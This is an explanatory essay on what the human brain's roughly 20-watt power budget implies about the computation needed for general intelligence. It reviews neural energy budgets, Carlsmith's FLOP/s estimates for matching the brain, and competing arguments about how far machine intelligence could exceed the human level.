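# The Human Brain's Energy Efficiency as Evidence About the Compute Needed for General Intelligence

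## The argument from the brain's 20 watts

The human brain runs on about 20 watts, roughly what a dim light bulb draws. That is enough for a person to learn a language, plan a journey, prove a theorem or take up a new trade. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) call this breadth of ability general intelligence, and they call a machine that has it at about the human level artificial general intelligence (AGI). Large AI systems draw far more power than a brain does. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) opens by contrasting the megawatt-hours of electricity it takes to train a large model with the 20 watts on which the brain manages "high-level cognition".

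People have used the brain's 20 watts as evidence about how much computation general intelligence needs and how far above the human level machines could go, and have reached quite different conclusions. Published figures for the brain's power use range from 10 to 20 watts, but a factor of two hardly matters in an argument about factors of thousands and millions.

The argument has four premises:

1. The human brain achieves general intelligence on about 20 watts.
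2. This corresponds to some limited number of operations per second.
3. A machine could do what the brain does with no more operations than that.
4. Physics allows far more computation than that.

The conclusion is that human-level cognition needs only a tiny fraction of the computation available. The brain's efficiency, the amount of computation general intelligence needs, and the amount available are easy to confuse, but evidence about one is often weak evidence about the others.

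### Watts, operations and spikes

Energy is measured in joules, and lifting an apple one metre takes about one joule. A watt is one joule per second, so the brain uses 20 joules every second and a little under half a kilowatt-hour a day. Most quantities in this subject are uncertain by large factors, so people compare them in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. The number 10^15 is a one followed by fifteen zeros.

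An operation is one elementary step of computation, so the number of operations depends on what counts as a step. For computers, the usual choice is the floating-point operation, or FLOP. Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain*, defines a FLOP as one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers stored in a format like scientific notation. FLOP/s is the number of FLOPs per second.

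The brain has no such natural unit. It contains roughly 10^11 cells called neurons. A neuron signals by sending a brief electrical pulse, called a spike, down a branching fibre that meets other neurons at synapses. There the spike can trigger a release of chemicals that makes the next neuron more or less likely to fire. Many estimates count synaptic events, each of which is one spike arriving at one synapse. Others add the processing inside each neuron's branches, or slower chemical signals. Sharma (2026) notes in *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* that these additions raise the total by orders of magnitude. Carlsmith's own range for a computer that could do the brain's work is 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

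Power and computation meet in a short formula:

operations per second = watts × operations per joule

The last term in the formula is energy efficiency. Without a value for it, 20 watts cannot be converted into a number of operations, so the second premise does not follow from the first. One can try to estimate the efficiency from biology. Merkle (1989), in *Energy Limits to the Computational Power of the Human Brain*, considered both synapse operations and the travel of signals along nerve fibres as candidates for the basic step. A signal in an insulated fibre jumps between gaps in the insulation. *Energetics of the Brain and AI* (Sandberg 2016) reports that Merkle put the energy of one jump at 5×10^-15 joules and the usable power at 10 watts, which gives 2×10^15 jumps per second.

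More often, writers calculate the brain's efficiency from an estimate of its operation count. Sharma's central estimate is 10^16 operations per second, give or take an order of magnitude, and dividing that by 20 watts gives 5×10^14 operations per joule. Because this efficiency is derived from the operation count, it cannot serve as independent support for that count.

Erasing a bit is another kind of step, distinct from a FLOP or a synaptic event. A bit is erased when its earlier state cannot be recovered from its later one. The Landauer bound is the least heat a device must release for each bit it erases. It equals kT ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature, or about 3×10^-21 joules at body temperature. Sharma warns that a single FLOP corresponds to many changes of individual bits, so a table comparing chips, brains and the Landauer bound gives only a rough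 comparison.

### What the brain proves by existing

A working example shows that something is possible with a given amount of energy. Sandberg calls the energy the brain's computation uses "merely a proof of existence" for systems that effective, and adds that other systems might perform the same mental tasks far more or far less efficiently. The first premise is well supported, since brains exist and run on 20 watts.

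The evidence is weaker for the third premise. Carlsmith compares the problem to that of a builder who wants to know whether a stock of bricks is enough to build a bridge and has only one old bridge to study. If the old bridge is brick, the builder can count its bricks and learn that this many are enough, but not how few would do. If it is steel, the builder must first estimate how many bricks would replace the steel, and that estimate could be too high or too low. The brain is like the steel bridge because it is not made of digital arithmetic. Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to match the brain's performance, but only with the right software, which may be very hard to create.

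The phrase "no more" in the third premise also needs care, because a machine could match the brain's operation count and still use far more power. Sharma adopts 10^12 FLOP per joule as a realistic figure for AI hardware in 2026, after losses to memory, cooling and idle time. At that efficiency, 10^16 FLOP/s takes 10 kilowatts, 500 times the brain's 20 watts. This wouldn't refute the premise as stated, but it would refute a version stated in watts, at least for present chips.

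The 20 watts also leave out training compute, the total computation used to produce a system. They cover only running compute, which a finished system uses while it performs tasks. A machine-learning system learns by running many times with adjustments along the way. AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go, trained on about 5 million games, as Carlsmith points out. Someone with enough compute to run a brain-sized model may therefore have far too little to train one. An adult brain is likewise the product of a childhood and a long evolution, and the 20-watt figure includes neither.

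### A tiny fraction of what?

The conclusion of the argument has two readings, and much of the disagreement about it comes from mixing them up.

The efficiency reading compares the brain with the most that any device could compute on the same 20 watts. The conclusion then means that the brain wastes nearly all of its energy relative to physical limits, and that a much better design could think as well on much less power or do far more on the same 20 watts. The scale reading compares one brain with all the power and hardware that people could put to use, so the conclusion means that a human mind needs only a small share of those resources.

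The scale reading can hold even if the efficiency reading fails. If no device could do the brain's work on less than 20 watts, there would be no room to improve on the brain's efficiency. But a 200-megawatt data centre could still run ten million machines as efficient as the brain, or ten thousand that were a thousand times less efficient.

Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company Google DeepMind, made the scale argument in an episode of the company's podcast, *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025). He compared the brain's 20 watts and few pounds of weight with a data centre's 200 megawatts and several million pounds. Signals in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, repeat at 100 or 200 hertz and move at about 30 metres per second, while those in a data centre can repeat at 10 billion hertz and move at the speed of light. The data centre's figures are six to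 eight orders of magnitude larger on each of the four measures, and Legg concluded that human intelligence is "absolutely not" the upper limit. His argument doesn't depend on how close the brain comes to any thermodynamic bound, but it does assume that more resources lead to more intelligence, which the ratios don't establish. Ten million times the brain's power might produce one much greater mind or only a large number of ordinary ones.

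Efficiency still matters to the scale reading because it determines how many brain-equivalents a given amount of power can run. By Sharma's figures, the world's data centres drew an average of 47 gigawatts in 2024, as much as 2.3 billion brains use. If all of that power went into AI computation at 10^12 FLOP per joule, it would provide about 5 million brain-equivalents at 10^16 FLOP/s each, which is about 500 times fewer but still a very large number. Sharma's own estimate for 2024 spans a wider range and is mostly lower, because cooling takes some of the electricity and most of the computers were doing other work.

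Conversely, the brain might perform only a millionth of the computation that physics allows on 20 watts, while every machine people know how to build would need a power station to run a single mind. The efficiency reading would then be true but of little practical use.

### Three conclusions from one number

Some writers conclude that there is ample room for improvement on the brain. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, argues from efficiency. In a passage quoted in *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, he says that neurons must pump thousands of ions in and out of each stretch of fibre before it can fire again, which makes the brain's computation about half a million times less efficient than the thermodynamic limit. Legg reaches a similar conclusion by arguing from scale. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, also think AI is unlikely to level off near human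 intelligence, at least where many AI systems work together, but they base this on the ways digital systems gain from more computation, such as faster processing, larger memory and exact copying. They list the Landauer bound among the physical limits on any superintelligence, but do not treat it as a reason to expect AI to stop near the human level.

Jacob Cannell argues in *Brain Efficiency* that the brain is at or within about an order of magnitude of the practical efficiency limit for a device of its size, which contradicts Yudkowsky's figure. Cannell uses this claim to predict the speed of takeoff, AI's passage from human level to far beyond it. If the brain were six orders of magnitude below the limit, hardware could keep improving by about that much after machines matched the brain. But if the brain is already near the limit, matching it uses up most of the available improvement, so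 Cannell expects a slower takeoff.

*High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) goes further and puts the brain's power for computing and communication at 1.26 times the Landauer limit. That result assumes that the brain performs more than 6×10^18 operations per second, well above Carlsmith's range, and that each operation erases 128 bits. If each operation erased one bit, the ratio would be about 160. Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence* argues more narrowly that brains with more neurons or faster signals would soon run into physical limits. That argument applies to machines only if they face the same constraints.

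The third conclusion is that machine intelligence would require too much energy. In a 2015 essay that Sandberg quotes, the physicist Lawrence Krauss estimated that a computer with the human mind's storage and processing capability would need more than 10 terawatts, within a factor of two of what all humanity then used. That is 10^12 times the power of a 10-watt brain. Krauss estimated that closing this gap would take 40 doublings of efficiency at three years each, or about 120 years.

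Sandberg objected that 10 terawatts, at the average energy per operation of computers at the time, would support 4×10^20 operations per second, more than most estimates of what the brain does. Sandberg also put the doubling time for computers' energy efficiency at 1.57 years, which roughly halves the wait. Sharma's figure of 10 kilowatts is a billionth of Krauss's 10 terawatts. Krauss's estimate is therefore too high, but a more modest worry remains, because 10 kilowatts is a lot for one mind if people want billions of them, and that figure excludes the energy used for training.

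These conclusions conflict less than they seem to. Yudkowsky and Cannell do disagree about how close the brain is to a physical limit, but Legg could be right whichever of them is right. Krauss's estimate concerned the machines of 2015 and the pace at which engineers improve them, so it bears on what people can build and when, but hardly on what physics allows.

The premises therefore need different evidence. Nobody seriously disputes that the brain runs on about 20 watts, but how much of that power goes to computation depends on how its cells use energy. The second premise needs a defensible count of the brain's operations per second. The third, that a machine could achieve general intelligence with no more, depends on whether general intelligence needs all the computation a brain performs. Comparing the brain with current chips and AI models tests this premise in practice. The premise covers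 only the compute needed to run an intelligent system, so what it takes to produce one is a separate question. For the fourth premise, the efficiency reading depends on the Landauer bound and how close the brain comes to it, and the scale reading depends on whether energy supply would limit intelligence at or above the human level.

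## What the brain spends its energy on

The brain's main fuel is glucose, a sugar that its cells burn with oxygen from the blood. Researchers can calculate how much power the brain uses from how fast it consumes glucose or oxygen. In positron-emission tomography (PET), they inject a radioactive substance that resembles glucose. Brain cells absorb it like glucose but cannot break it down past the first steps, so it stays inside them and the scanner can measure how much each region absorbed. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks changes in blood flow and oxygen, which follow brain activity less directly.

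*The Cost of Cortical Computation* (Lennie, 2003) reports that a young adult's brain typically uses 77 milligrams of glucose a minute. Completely burning a milligram of glucose releases about 15.6 joules, so this equals 20 watts. *The metabolic costs of cognition* (Jamadar, Behler and colleagues, 2025) uses a figure of about 17 watts. Some lower figures come from a calculation reported in *You're a Dim Bulb* (Zimmer, 2006), which found that 10 watts, or 207 kilocalories a day, would support a brain of about 1,000 grams, while one of average size needs about 15 watts. Besides glucose, brain tissue can get some energy from amino acids, according to *How Much Energy Does It Take to Think* (Quanta Magazine, 2025).

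Cells must use glucose to make ATP, a small molecule that delivers energy wherever the cell needs it, before they can send signals. One glucose molecule yields about 30 ATP, and each ATP releases about 8.3×10^-20 joules when a cell breaks it down. A little over half of the energy in glucose ends up in ATP, and the rest turns into heat. A 20-watt brain therefore gets about 11 watts from ATP.

### Mental effort adds about one watt

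Jamadar and colleagues report that concentrating on a task raises the brain's energy use by only about 5% over rest, or roughly one watt. Louis Sokoloff, Seymour Kety and their colleagues had noticed this small change more than half a century before *The restless brain* drew attention to it again. Individual regions change much more. Lennie cites measurements in which glucose use in the visual cortex rose by about 50% when people went from darkness to a rich, flickering display. Some other regions become less active during a task, which partly offsets increases like this.

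The extra watt doesn't account for all of the brain's useful work. A resting brain also does things like consolidate memories, and its background activity seems to keep it ready for whatever comes next. Jamadar and colleagues describe theoretical work suggesting that a much quieter brain would use less energy but start new tasks sluggishly. If so, the brain could not do the thinking that uses the extra watt without the other 19.

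### The cost of a spike

Most of the ATP used for signalling goes to moving ions, which are electrically charged atoms. A neuron keeps sodium ions mostly outside and potassium ions mostly inside, which produces a voltage across its membrane called the resting potential. Because ions leak through the membrane, pumps have to keep moving them back. Spikes and incoming signals at synapses let in more sodium, which the pumps must also remove. A pump expels three sodium ions for each ATP molecule it uses, so one can estimate how much ATP a signal requires by dividing the number of sodium ions it lets in by three.

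Attwell and Laughlin (2001), in *An energy budget for signaling in the grey matter of the brain*, estimated the energy a spike uses in rats. Grey matter is the tissue that contains the neurons' bodies and most of their synapses. They assumed a typical output fibre is 4 centimetres long, counting all its branches, and 0.3 micrometres thick. From the size of the voltage change in a spike, they calculated that at least 2.9×10^8 sodium ions must enter the fibre and the rest of the cell. They multiplied this by four because potassium flows out while sodium is still flowing in, which partly cancels the sodium's effect. Pumping three sodium ions back out uses one ATP, so the spike itself uses 3.8×10^8 ATP.

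The spike then reaches about 8,000 synapses. Attwell and Laughlin assumed that a quarter of them respond, each releasing one packet of glutamate, the chemical that most synapses in the cortex use. Each packet takes about 164,000 ATP, or 1.4×10^-14 joules, mostly to pump out the ions that enter the receiving neuron. The 2,000 packets take 3.3×10^8 ATP, which brings the total for one spike to 7.1×10^8 ATP, or 6×10^-11 joules.

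The factor of four was too high. It came from the squid's giant nerve fibre, and later recordings showed that neurons in the mammalian cortex let in only about 24% more sodium than the minimum. *Updated energy budgets for neural computation in the neocortex and cerebellum* (Howarth, Gleeson and Attwell, 2012) recalculates the budget with the new value, which lowers the energy used by the spike itself to about 1.2×10^8 ATP molecules. The spike's share of signalling energy fell from 47% to 21%, while the share used by the receiving side of synapses rose from 34% to 50%.

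According to *Constancy and trade-offs in the neuroanatomical and metabolic design*, the early budgets also assumed that too few synapses respond to each spike, which made synapses' share of energy use look too small. Both corrections increase that share, so it is fairly safe to say that synapses use more energy than any other part of signalling in the cortex. The exact shares are less certain, because these budgets infer ATP use from ion currents. The neuroscientist Michael Häusser told The Scientist, in *Neurons don't waste energy*, that researchers still needed to measure the energy budget of neurons directly.

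### Where the budgets disagree

The table gives each use as a share of all the energy the cortex consumes, including housekeeping, the upkeep any cell needs whether or not it is signalling.

| Use of energy | Attwell and Laughlin (rat) | Howarth and colleagues (rat) | Lennie (human) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resting potentials | 10% | 15% | 38% |
| Spikes | 35% | 16% | 13%, including synapses |
| Synapses | 30% | 44% | counted with spikes |
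| Housekeeping | 25% | 25% | about 50% |

The estimate for housekeeping is the least certain. Blocking the ion pumps roughly halves the energy use of brain tissue, which suggests that the other half goes to processes other than ion pumping. Attwell and Laughlin put housekeeping at only 25% because grey matter uses more energy per gram than the brain as a whole, so the same amount of housekeeping makes up a smaller share of the total.

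In *Non-signalling energy use in the developing rat brain*, Engl, Jolivet and colleagues (2016) measured the energy used by several processes other than signalling. They blocked one process at a time in brain slices from young rats and recorded how much oxygen consumption fell. Rebuilding the two kinds of protein filament that give cells their shape accounted for 25% and 22% of oxygen consumption, and making fats accounted for another 18%. Making proteins used little energy. Young brains are still growing, so the shares may well differ in adults.

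Researchers also disagree about what counts as signalling. Jamadar and colleagues report that signalling takes 70% of the energy in grey matter and 18% in white matter, which is mainly long-distance fibres. They leave resting potentials out of signalling, whereas Attwell and Laughlin include them. Either choice is defensible, since a neuron cannot fire without its resting potential, but maintaining that potential does not itself transmit a signal. Even an idle synapse uses energy to stay ready to transmit. When researchers silenced rat synapses with a toxin, a pump on the packets of transmitter still accounted for about 44% of the energy a resting synapse used, according to Live Science's *We finally know why the brain uses so much energy*.

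### How energy limits the firing rate

Human neurons have longer fibres and more synapses than rat neurons. Lennie estimated that each human neuron has about 17,500 synapses. Scaling up the 2001 figures, Lennie calculated that a spike in the human cortex uses 2.4×10^9 ATP, or 2×10^-10 joules. Synapses account for about 60% of that. Their share averages about 80,000 ATP, or 7×10^-15 joules, per synaptic event when divided among all 17,500 synapses, including the half that Lennie assumed would not respond.

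Such expensive spikes must be rare, and Lennie worked out how rare:

1. The cortex weighs about 475 grams and uses 0.40 micromoles of glucose per gram per minute. At 30 ATP per glucose molecule, that supplies 3.4×10^21 ATP a minute.
2. About half of this, 1.7×10^21, goes to the ion pumps.
3. Maintaining resting potentials takes 1.3×10^21, which leaves about 3.9×10^20 for spikes and their effects.
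4. The pumps need 2.2×10^9 ATP per spike, and the cortex has 1.9×10^10 neurons. Each neuron can therefore afford about nine spikes a minute, or 0.16 per second.

The estimated rate is sensitive to the assumptions because the energy left for spikes is a small difference between two large numbers. If the pumps used 60% of the ATP instead of half, the rate would rise to 0.30 per second, and at 40% it would fall to 0.02. Lennie also tried a set of assumptions that all favored a higher rate, and got 0.94. Spikes were later found to use less energy than he assumed, but that change alone would raise the estimate only to about 0.22.

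The general conclusion is more reliable than the exact figure. By Lennie's best estimates, if every cortical neuron averaged 1.8 spikes per second, the spiking would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses, and at 13 per second it would take more than the whole body uses. The research group AI Impacts went through the same calculation and concluded that cortical neurons are unlikely to average much more than one spike per second. Attwell and Laughlin had assumed four spikes per second for rats.

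*Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron* (Herculano-Houzel, 2011) found that glucose use per neuron varies by only about 40% across six species of rodents and primates, including humans. Lennie estimated that a spike takes 3.3 times as much energy in a human neuron as in a rat neuron. If both neurons have about the same energy available, human neurons have to fire less often.

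Individual cortical neurons can still fire quickly, reaching up to 100 spikes per second for short periods in monkeys performing tasks. But Lennie calculated that the human cortex could keep only about one neuron in 312 firing at 50 spikes per second, and only if all the others stayed silent. This limit affects any count of the brain's operations based on synaptic events, because such a count is proportional to the average firing rate.

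Because the firing rate is low, the energy per synaptic event also depends heavily on whether upkeep is counted. The 80,000 ATP figure is only the additional energy used by one more event in a brain that is already running. Karbowski (2012), in *Approximate invariance of metabolic energy per synapse during development in mammalian brains*, instead divided the energy use of the primate cortex by its number of synapses and got 160,000 to 280,000 ATP per second for each synapse. At 0.16 spikes per second, a synapse receives one event about every six seconds, so each event's share of the total is 1 to 1.8 million ATP. This is 12 to 22 times the 80,000 ATP figure, entirely because it includes upkeep.

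### The cost of a bit

Another approach is to measure how much energy a neuron uses to transmit one bit of information. Laughlin, de Ruyter van Steveninck and Anderson did this in the blowfly's eye in 1998. BioNumbers' *Number of ATP hydrolysed to transmit a bit at a chemical synapse* describes how they recorded from light-sensitive cells in the intact retina and injected current to measure the cells' electrical resistance. From such recordings one can estimate how much sodium enters a cell, and therefore how much ATP its pumps need. Dividing the rate of ATP use by the rate at which the cell transmits information gives the ATP used per bit.

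"The metabolic cost of neural information" (Laughlin et al., 1998) found that transmitting a bit in the blowfly retina takes about 10^4 ATP molecules at a synapse, or 8×10^-16 joules. It takes 10^6 to 10^7 ATP, or roughly 10^-13 to 10^-12 joules, in a light-sensitive cell or a neuron that sends spikes. These figures are orders of magnitude above the thermodynamic minimum. A bit here measures how much information the signal carries about the light, so transmitting a bit is not the same operation as erasing one.

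The energy used per bit also varies. *Fly photoreceptors demonstrate energy-information trade-offs in neural coding* compares photoreceptors from four species of fly. The cells used about 20% of their maximum power even in the dark, so they used less energy per bit as they transmitted more. Mammals can also save energy by reducing precision. *Neocortex saves energy by reducing coding precision during food scarcity* reports that the visual cortex of underfed mice used 29% less ATP on incoming excitatory signals. Its neurons fired as often as before but represented what the mice saw less precisely.

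### How much of it is computing?

All of these budgets sort energy by what cells do with it. *Computation in the human cerebral cortex uses less than 0.2 watts* (Levy and Calvert, 2020) instead divides it between computation and communication. The paper defines a neuron's computation as combining its inputs into an estimate, which it then expresses in the time between its spikes, and communication as carrying the result to other neurons. It estimates the energy used for computation by adding up the ATP a neuron needs to reverse the excitatory currents it receives between spikes. The energy used for communication includes what is needed to produce the spikes, maintain the resting potentials of the output fibres and recycle transmitter packets.

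Their first version estimated that computation in the cortex uses 0.2 watts of ATP and communication more than 20 times as much. The version published in the journal PNAS in 2021 gave 0.1 watts for computation and 3.5 watts for communication, a ratio of 35. They also attributed 27% of the cortex's power to growing and maintaining synapses, which *Brain Power*, a commentary reposted on Vocal, interprets as the energy needed to remain able to learn.

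The ratio of energy used for communication to energy used for computation depends heavily on how the two are defined. In an earlier analysis, Levy, Berger and Fleidervish (2014) drew the line between them inside the neuron and assigned 99.998% of its energy use to communication. That leaves 0.002% for computation, compared with nearly 3% of the combined total in the 2021 paper, which Levy also worked on.

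So the share of the 20 watts that counts as computing could be all of it, the half to three-quarters that goes on signalling, or about 1%, since 0.1 watts of ATP takes about 0.2 watts of glucose. Dividing the brain's operations by 0.2 watts instead of 20 makes it look a hundred times more efficient. But this doesn't show that a mind could run on 0.2 watts, because its neurons also have to communicate. Using 0.2 watts also makes comparisons with computers unfair, because their power figures include moving data. Fetching two numbers from a chip's memory can take about 64,000 times as much energy as adding them, according to *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs*. The full 20 watts is therefore the better figure for comparisons with whole machines.

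The brain's own power use, roughly 20 watts, leaves out the support it gets from the rest of the body. The brain accounts for about 20% of an adult's resting energy use, so the whole person runs on roughly 100 watts. The body supplies the brain with glucose and oxygen and carries away its heat, as a data centre's power supply and cooling do for its chips. But the body also moves around, digests food and fights infections, so counting all 100 watts would overstate the energy used for thinking. A fair figure for comparison with a complete data centre is somewhere between 20 and 100 watts.

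## How many operations per second would match the brain

The brain does no floating-point arithmetic, so researchers estimate how many FLOP/s would be enough for a computer running the right software to perform every cognitive task a human brain can. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) compared several ways of making this estimate and consulted more than 30 experts.

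A task here is a relation between inputs and outputs. One example is reading a description of a complex software problem and writing code that solves it within an hour. A computer that did this would count as performing the task, regardless of how it worked internally or whether it was conscious.

Copying the brain in every detail would take far more computation. In 2018 the neuroscientist Henry Markram estimated that simulating the brain's molecules in real time would take about 4×10^29 FLOP/s. Most of that detail presumably doesn't affect how well a person writes code, but it is hard to tell which details do.

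### Counting synaptic events

Carlsmith puts most weight on the mechanistic method, which means estimating how much computation it takes to model the brain's parts closely enough to reproduce its performance. He reasons that a process inside a cell can matter to performance only if it changes the signals that the cell sends to other cells. A model that gets those signals right can leave out most of the cell's chemistry. For signals that cross synapses, the calculation goes like this:

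1. The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses.
2. Each synapse receives 0.1 to 1 spike per second on average, which makes 10^13 to 10^15 synaptic events per second.
3. Each event takes 1 to 100 FLOPs to model, which makes 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

The firing rate estimate is based largely on Lennie's energy budget, though experts who spoke to Carlsmith tended to use 1 to 10 spikes per second. Electrode recordings may give too high an average because they tend to pick up the most active cells. By one estimate, more than 90% of the neurons in a cat's primary visual cortex are nearly silent.

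One FLOP might be enough for a synaptic event because an arriving spike raises or lowers the receiving neuron's voltage by an amount that depends on the strength of the synapse, and a single addition can represent that. The numbers need not be very precise. Bartol and colleagues (2015) estimated that each synapse stores at least 4.7 bits, and Carlsmith guesses that 8-bit arithmetic would be enough. The upper figure of 100 FLOPs leaves room for complications such as the way a synapse's effect rises and fades over about 20 milliseconds, for which Sarpeshkar (2010) budgeted 40 FLOPs.

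Many earlier estimates also multiply the number of synapses by their firing rate, and they range from about 10^12 to 10^17 operations per second. They differ mainly because they assume different synapse counts and firing rates. Several assume rates of 10 or even 100 spikes per second, which are hard to believe given the brain's energy budget. The rough agreement among these estimates is not independent support for the method, because any flaw in it would affect them all.

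The final range spans four orders of magnitude, one from the number of synapses, one from the firing rate and two from the FLOPs per event. Carlsmith's choice to count FLOPs for a synapse only when a spike arrives matters more than any of these. Many brain simulations instead update every synapse at every time step, whether or not a spike has arrived. With steps of one millisecond, that takes 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s even at one FLOP per update, which is a thousand to ten thousand times the event-based estimate at one FLOP per event.

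Counting events seems better when the aim is to match performance, because a program has nothing to calculate for a synapse between spikes unless the synapse's strength is changing. But this assumes hardware that can skip idle synapses, and ordinary AI chips waste many operations multiplying by zero.

### Deciding when to fire

A neuron must also combine its inputs and either fire or stay quiet. This could add significantly to the total, even though synapses outnumber neurons by at least a thousand to one, because a model may have to recalculate the neuron's state at every time step, and there are thousands of time steps for each spike.

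The number of operations per second needed to simulate the brain depends on how detailed the model of each neuron is. The units in artificial neural networks just add up their inputs and apply a simple function, such as replacing negative totals with zero. Izhikevich's model uses two equations to reproduce many of the firing patterns of real neurons. The Hodgkin-Huxley model describes the ion currents through the cell's membrane. Carlsmith scaled each of these up to 10^11 neurons. He did the same with a much larger network that researchers had trained to imitate a single neuron from the cortex.

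| Model of a neuron | FLOPs per time step | Length of time step | FLOP/s for the whole brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple artificial unit | 1 | 10 ms | 10^13 |
| Izhikevich model | 13 | 1 ms | 10^15 |
| Hodgkin-Huxley model | 120 | 0.1 ms | 10^17 |
| Large network imitating a neuron | 10^7 | 1 ms | 10^21 |

The level of detail in the neuron model therefore changes the total by eight orders of magnitude, more than any factor in the synapse calculation. Carlsmith uses 10^13 to 10^17 operations per second for firing decisions and suspects that even the Hodgkin-Huxley model is more detailed than necessary.

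A circuit of about 30 neurons in the stomachs of crabs and their relatives, which produces rhythms that control the stomach's muscles, provides some support for this. Hodgkin-Huxley-type models reproduce the rhythms well, and very different settings for the neurons and synapses lead to much the same behaviour, so a model need not copy the biology exactly. But Eve Marder, an expert on this circuit, told Carlsmith that most models fail to capture how smoothly it moves from one mode of operation to another. Successes like this may also be a biased sample, because the circuits that simple models cannot handle remain unexplained.

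For most of the brain, neuroscientists do not know what task a circuit performs, so they cannot check whether a model of it is good enough. Even small nervous systems have been hard to simulate. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and researchers have had a map of their connections since 1986, but as of 2020 they had no simulation that behaved like the real worm across a wide range of situations. A shortage of FLOP/s does not seem to have been the main obstacle.

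### An allowance for learning

So far the model's synapses have had fixed strengths. But people can learn new skills, so a machine that matched them would have to learn too.

Some of the changes involved are too rare to add much. In adult mice, only 3% to 5% of dendritic spines, the tiny bumps where many synapses form, appear or disappear over two weeks. Changes in the strength of existing synapses happen far more often, and what they cost depends on how the brain learns, which is still unknown. Carlsmith considers several possibilities:

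- Under Hebbian rules, a synapse strengthens or weakens depending on the activity of the neurons on either side of it. An update might take 3 to 5 FLOPs.
- Gradient descent, the usual way to train artificial networks, works backward through the network to find how each connection should change. The backward pass costs about as much as the forward one, so learning roughly doubles the total.
- Benna and Fusi (2016) modelled each synapse as several variables that change at different speeds, which helps to keep new memories from overwriting old ones. This might multiply the cost by anything from 2 to 30.

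Up to 100 FLOPs per synaptic event covers all of these, at least when starting from a simple model of the synapse. Adding synapses, firing decisions and learning gives 3×10^13 to 3×10^17 FLOP/s, but the inputs are so rough that Carlsmith ignores the factor of three and keeps the range at 10^13 to 10^17. Learning could still require more than this if the relevant variables need updating every millisecond and not just when spikes arrive.

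### Reasons the range might be too low

The largest uncertainty about firing decisions concerns dendrites, the branches through which a neuron receives most of its inputs. Dendrites can produce their own spikes, but simple models treat them as wires that carry signals to the cell body. Moore and colleagues (2017) recorded dendritic spikes in living animals at five to ten times the rate of spikes in the cell body, so a single neuron might work more like a small network.

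Even so, computation in the dendrites might not add many FLOPs. Dario Amodei, a technical adviser on Carlsmith's project, suggested an argument based on their branching shape. Suppose a neuron adds up 1,000 inputs, at one FLOP each, and then applies a function that takes 10 FLOPs, for a total of 1,010. If the inputs are instead divided among ten branches, each of which applies its own function before passing its result to the cell body, the total rises only to 1,120. A dendritic tree cannot have more branching points than inputs, so even a very elaborate one would need roughly ten times as many FLOPs as the plain neuron.

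This argument is weaker if the estimate counts synaptic operations only when a spike arrives. A neuron with 1,000 inputs that each receive one spike per second gets only about one spike per millisecond. If its branches must still be recalculated every millisecond, they could easily take a hundred times as much compute as its synapses.

Beniaguev and colleagues (2020) arrived at a far higher number by experiment. They trained artificial neural networks to predict, millisecond by millisecond, the spikes and voltage of a detailed computer model of a large cortical neuron. A good fit required a network with seven layers of 128 channels each. When they removed the currents through NMDA receptors from the model, a single hidden layer of 128 units was enough, so most of the complexity came from those receptors. The large network uses about 2×10^10 FLOP/s, so one for every neuron in the brain would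 use about 2×10^21 FLOP/s.

Beniaguev and colleagues pointed out that their network sets an upper limit on what it takes to imitate the neuron, because a more thorough search might find a smaller one. They also required it to match spike times and voltages very precisely, which the brain's tasks may not require. Earlier, Poirazi and colleagues (2003) found that a two-layer network explained 94% of the variation in a detailed neuron model's response, compared with 82% for a one-layer network.

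Also, a neuron that takes a lot of computation to imitate can't necessarily do everything that much computation could do. Carlsmith points out that predicting a hurricane may take a supercomputer, but a hurricane can't do whatever a supercomputer can. Beniaguev and colleagues suggested testing the neuron's abilities directly by teaching a real neuron of this type a task such as classifying handwritten digits. If it succeeded, the case for very high estimates would be much stronger.

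Some high estimates would also follow if the brain learns by adjusting its ion channels, the pores that let ions cross a neuron's membrane. Konrad Kording, a neuroscientist, suggested to Carlsmith that the brain might adjust these as well as its synapses. It has far more channels than synapses, so modelling changes in each one would take a lot of compute. Current techniques are very bad at measuring such changes, which makes the idea hard to rule out but gives little reason to believe it.

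Glia, the brain's other main type of cell, are less likely to change the estimate much. Some glia, called astrocytes, can detect individual synaptic events and seem to help with learning. But much of their signalling takes seconds, and the brain has about as many glia as neurons, rather than the ten times as many that textbooks once claimed. Zhu and colleagues (2012) estimated that a non-neuronal cell uses about 3% as much energy as a neuron. Even if the average glial cell took as many FLOPs to model as the average neuron, the total would only about double, which is small compared with the other uncertainties.

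### Reasons it might be too high

Modelling every neuron separately could waste computation. Wärnberg and Kumar (2017) report that activity in local networks of thousands of neurons varies along only about ten independent dimensions. The brain may use many neurons for each variable because single neurons are unreliable, a problem that digital computers do not share. If so, a program could track the variables and ignore the individual cells. However, laboratory animals usually perform very simple tasks, so their neural activity may vary less than it could.

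The mechanistic method also overestimates the computing power of machines that people understand. The V100, a graphics chip on sale when Carlsmith wrote, has about 2×10^10 transistors and a clock that ticks 10^9 times a second. Someone who did not know how it worked might assume one FLOP per transistor per tick and estimate 2×10^19 FLOP/s. The chip delivers about 10^14, so the estimate would be 200,000 times too high. Counting synapses could similarly overestimate the brain's computing power, although nobody can say by how much. It could also give too low a figure, if a model built at that level misses something essential.

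On balance, Carlsmith is persuaded more by the arguments that less computation would suffice than by the arguments that more is needed. That seems right for the modest claim that 10^17 operations per second is enough. The high estimates mostly reflect how much computation it can take to imitate a neuron faithfully, but the task is to match what the whole brain achieves.

### Scaling up from vision

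The functional method starts with a part of the brain whose job computers can already do, then scales up the computation they need for that job to the whole brain. This avoids having to decide which biological details matter.

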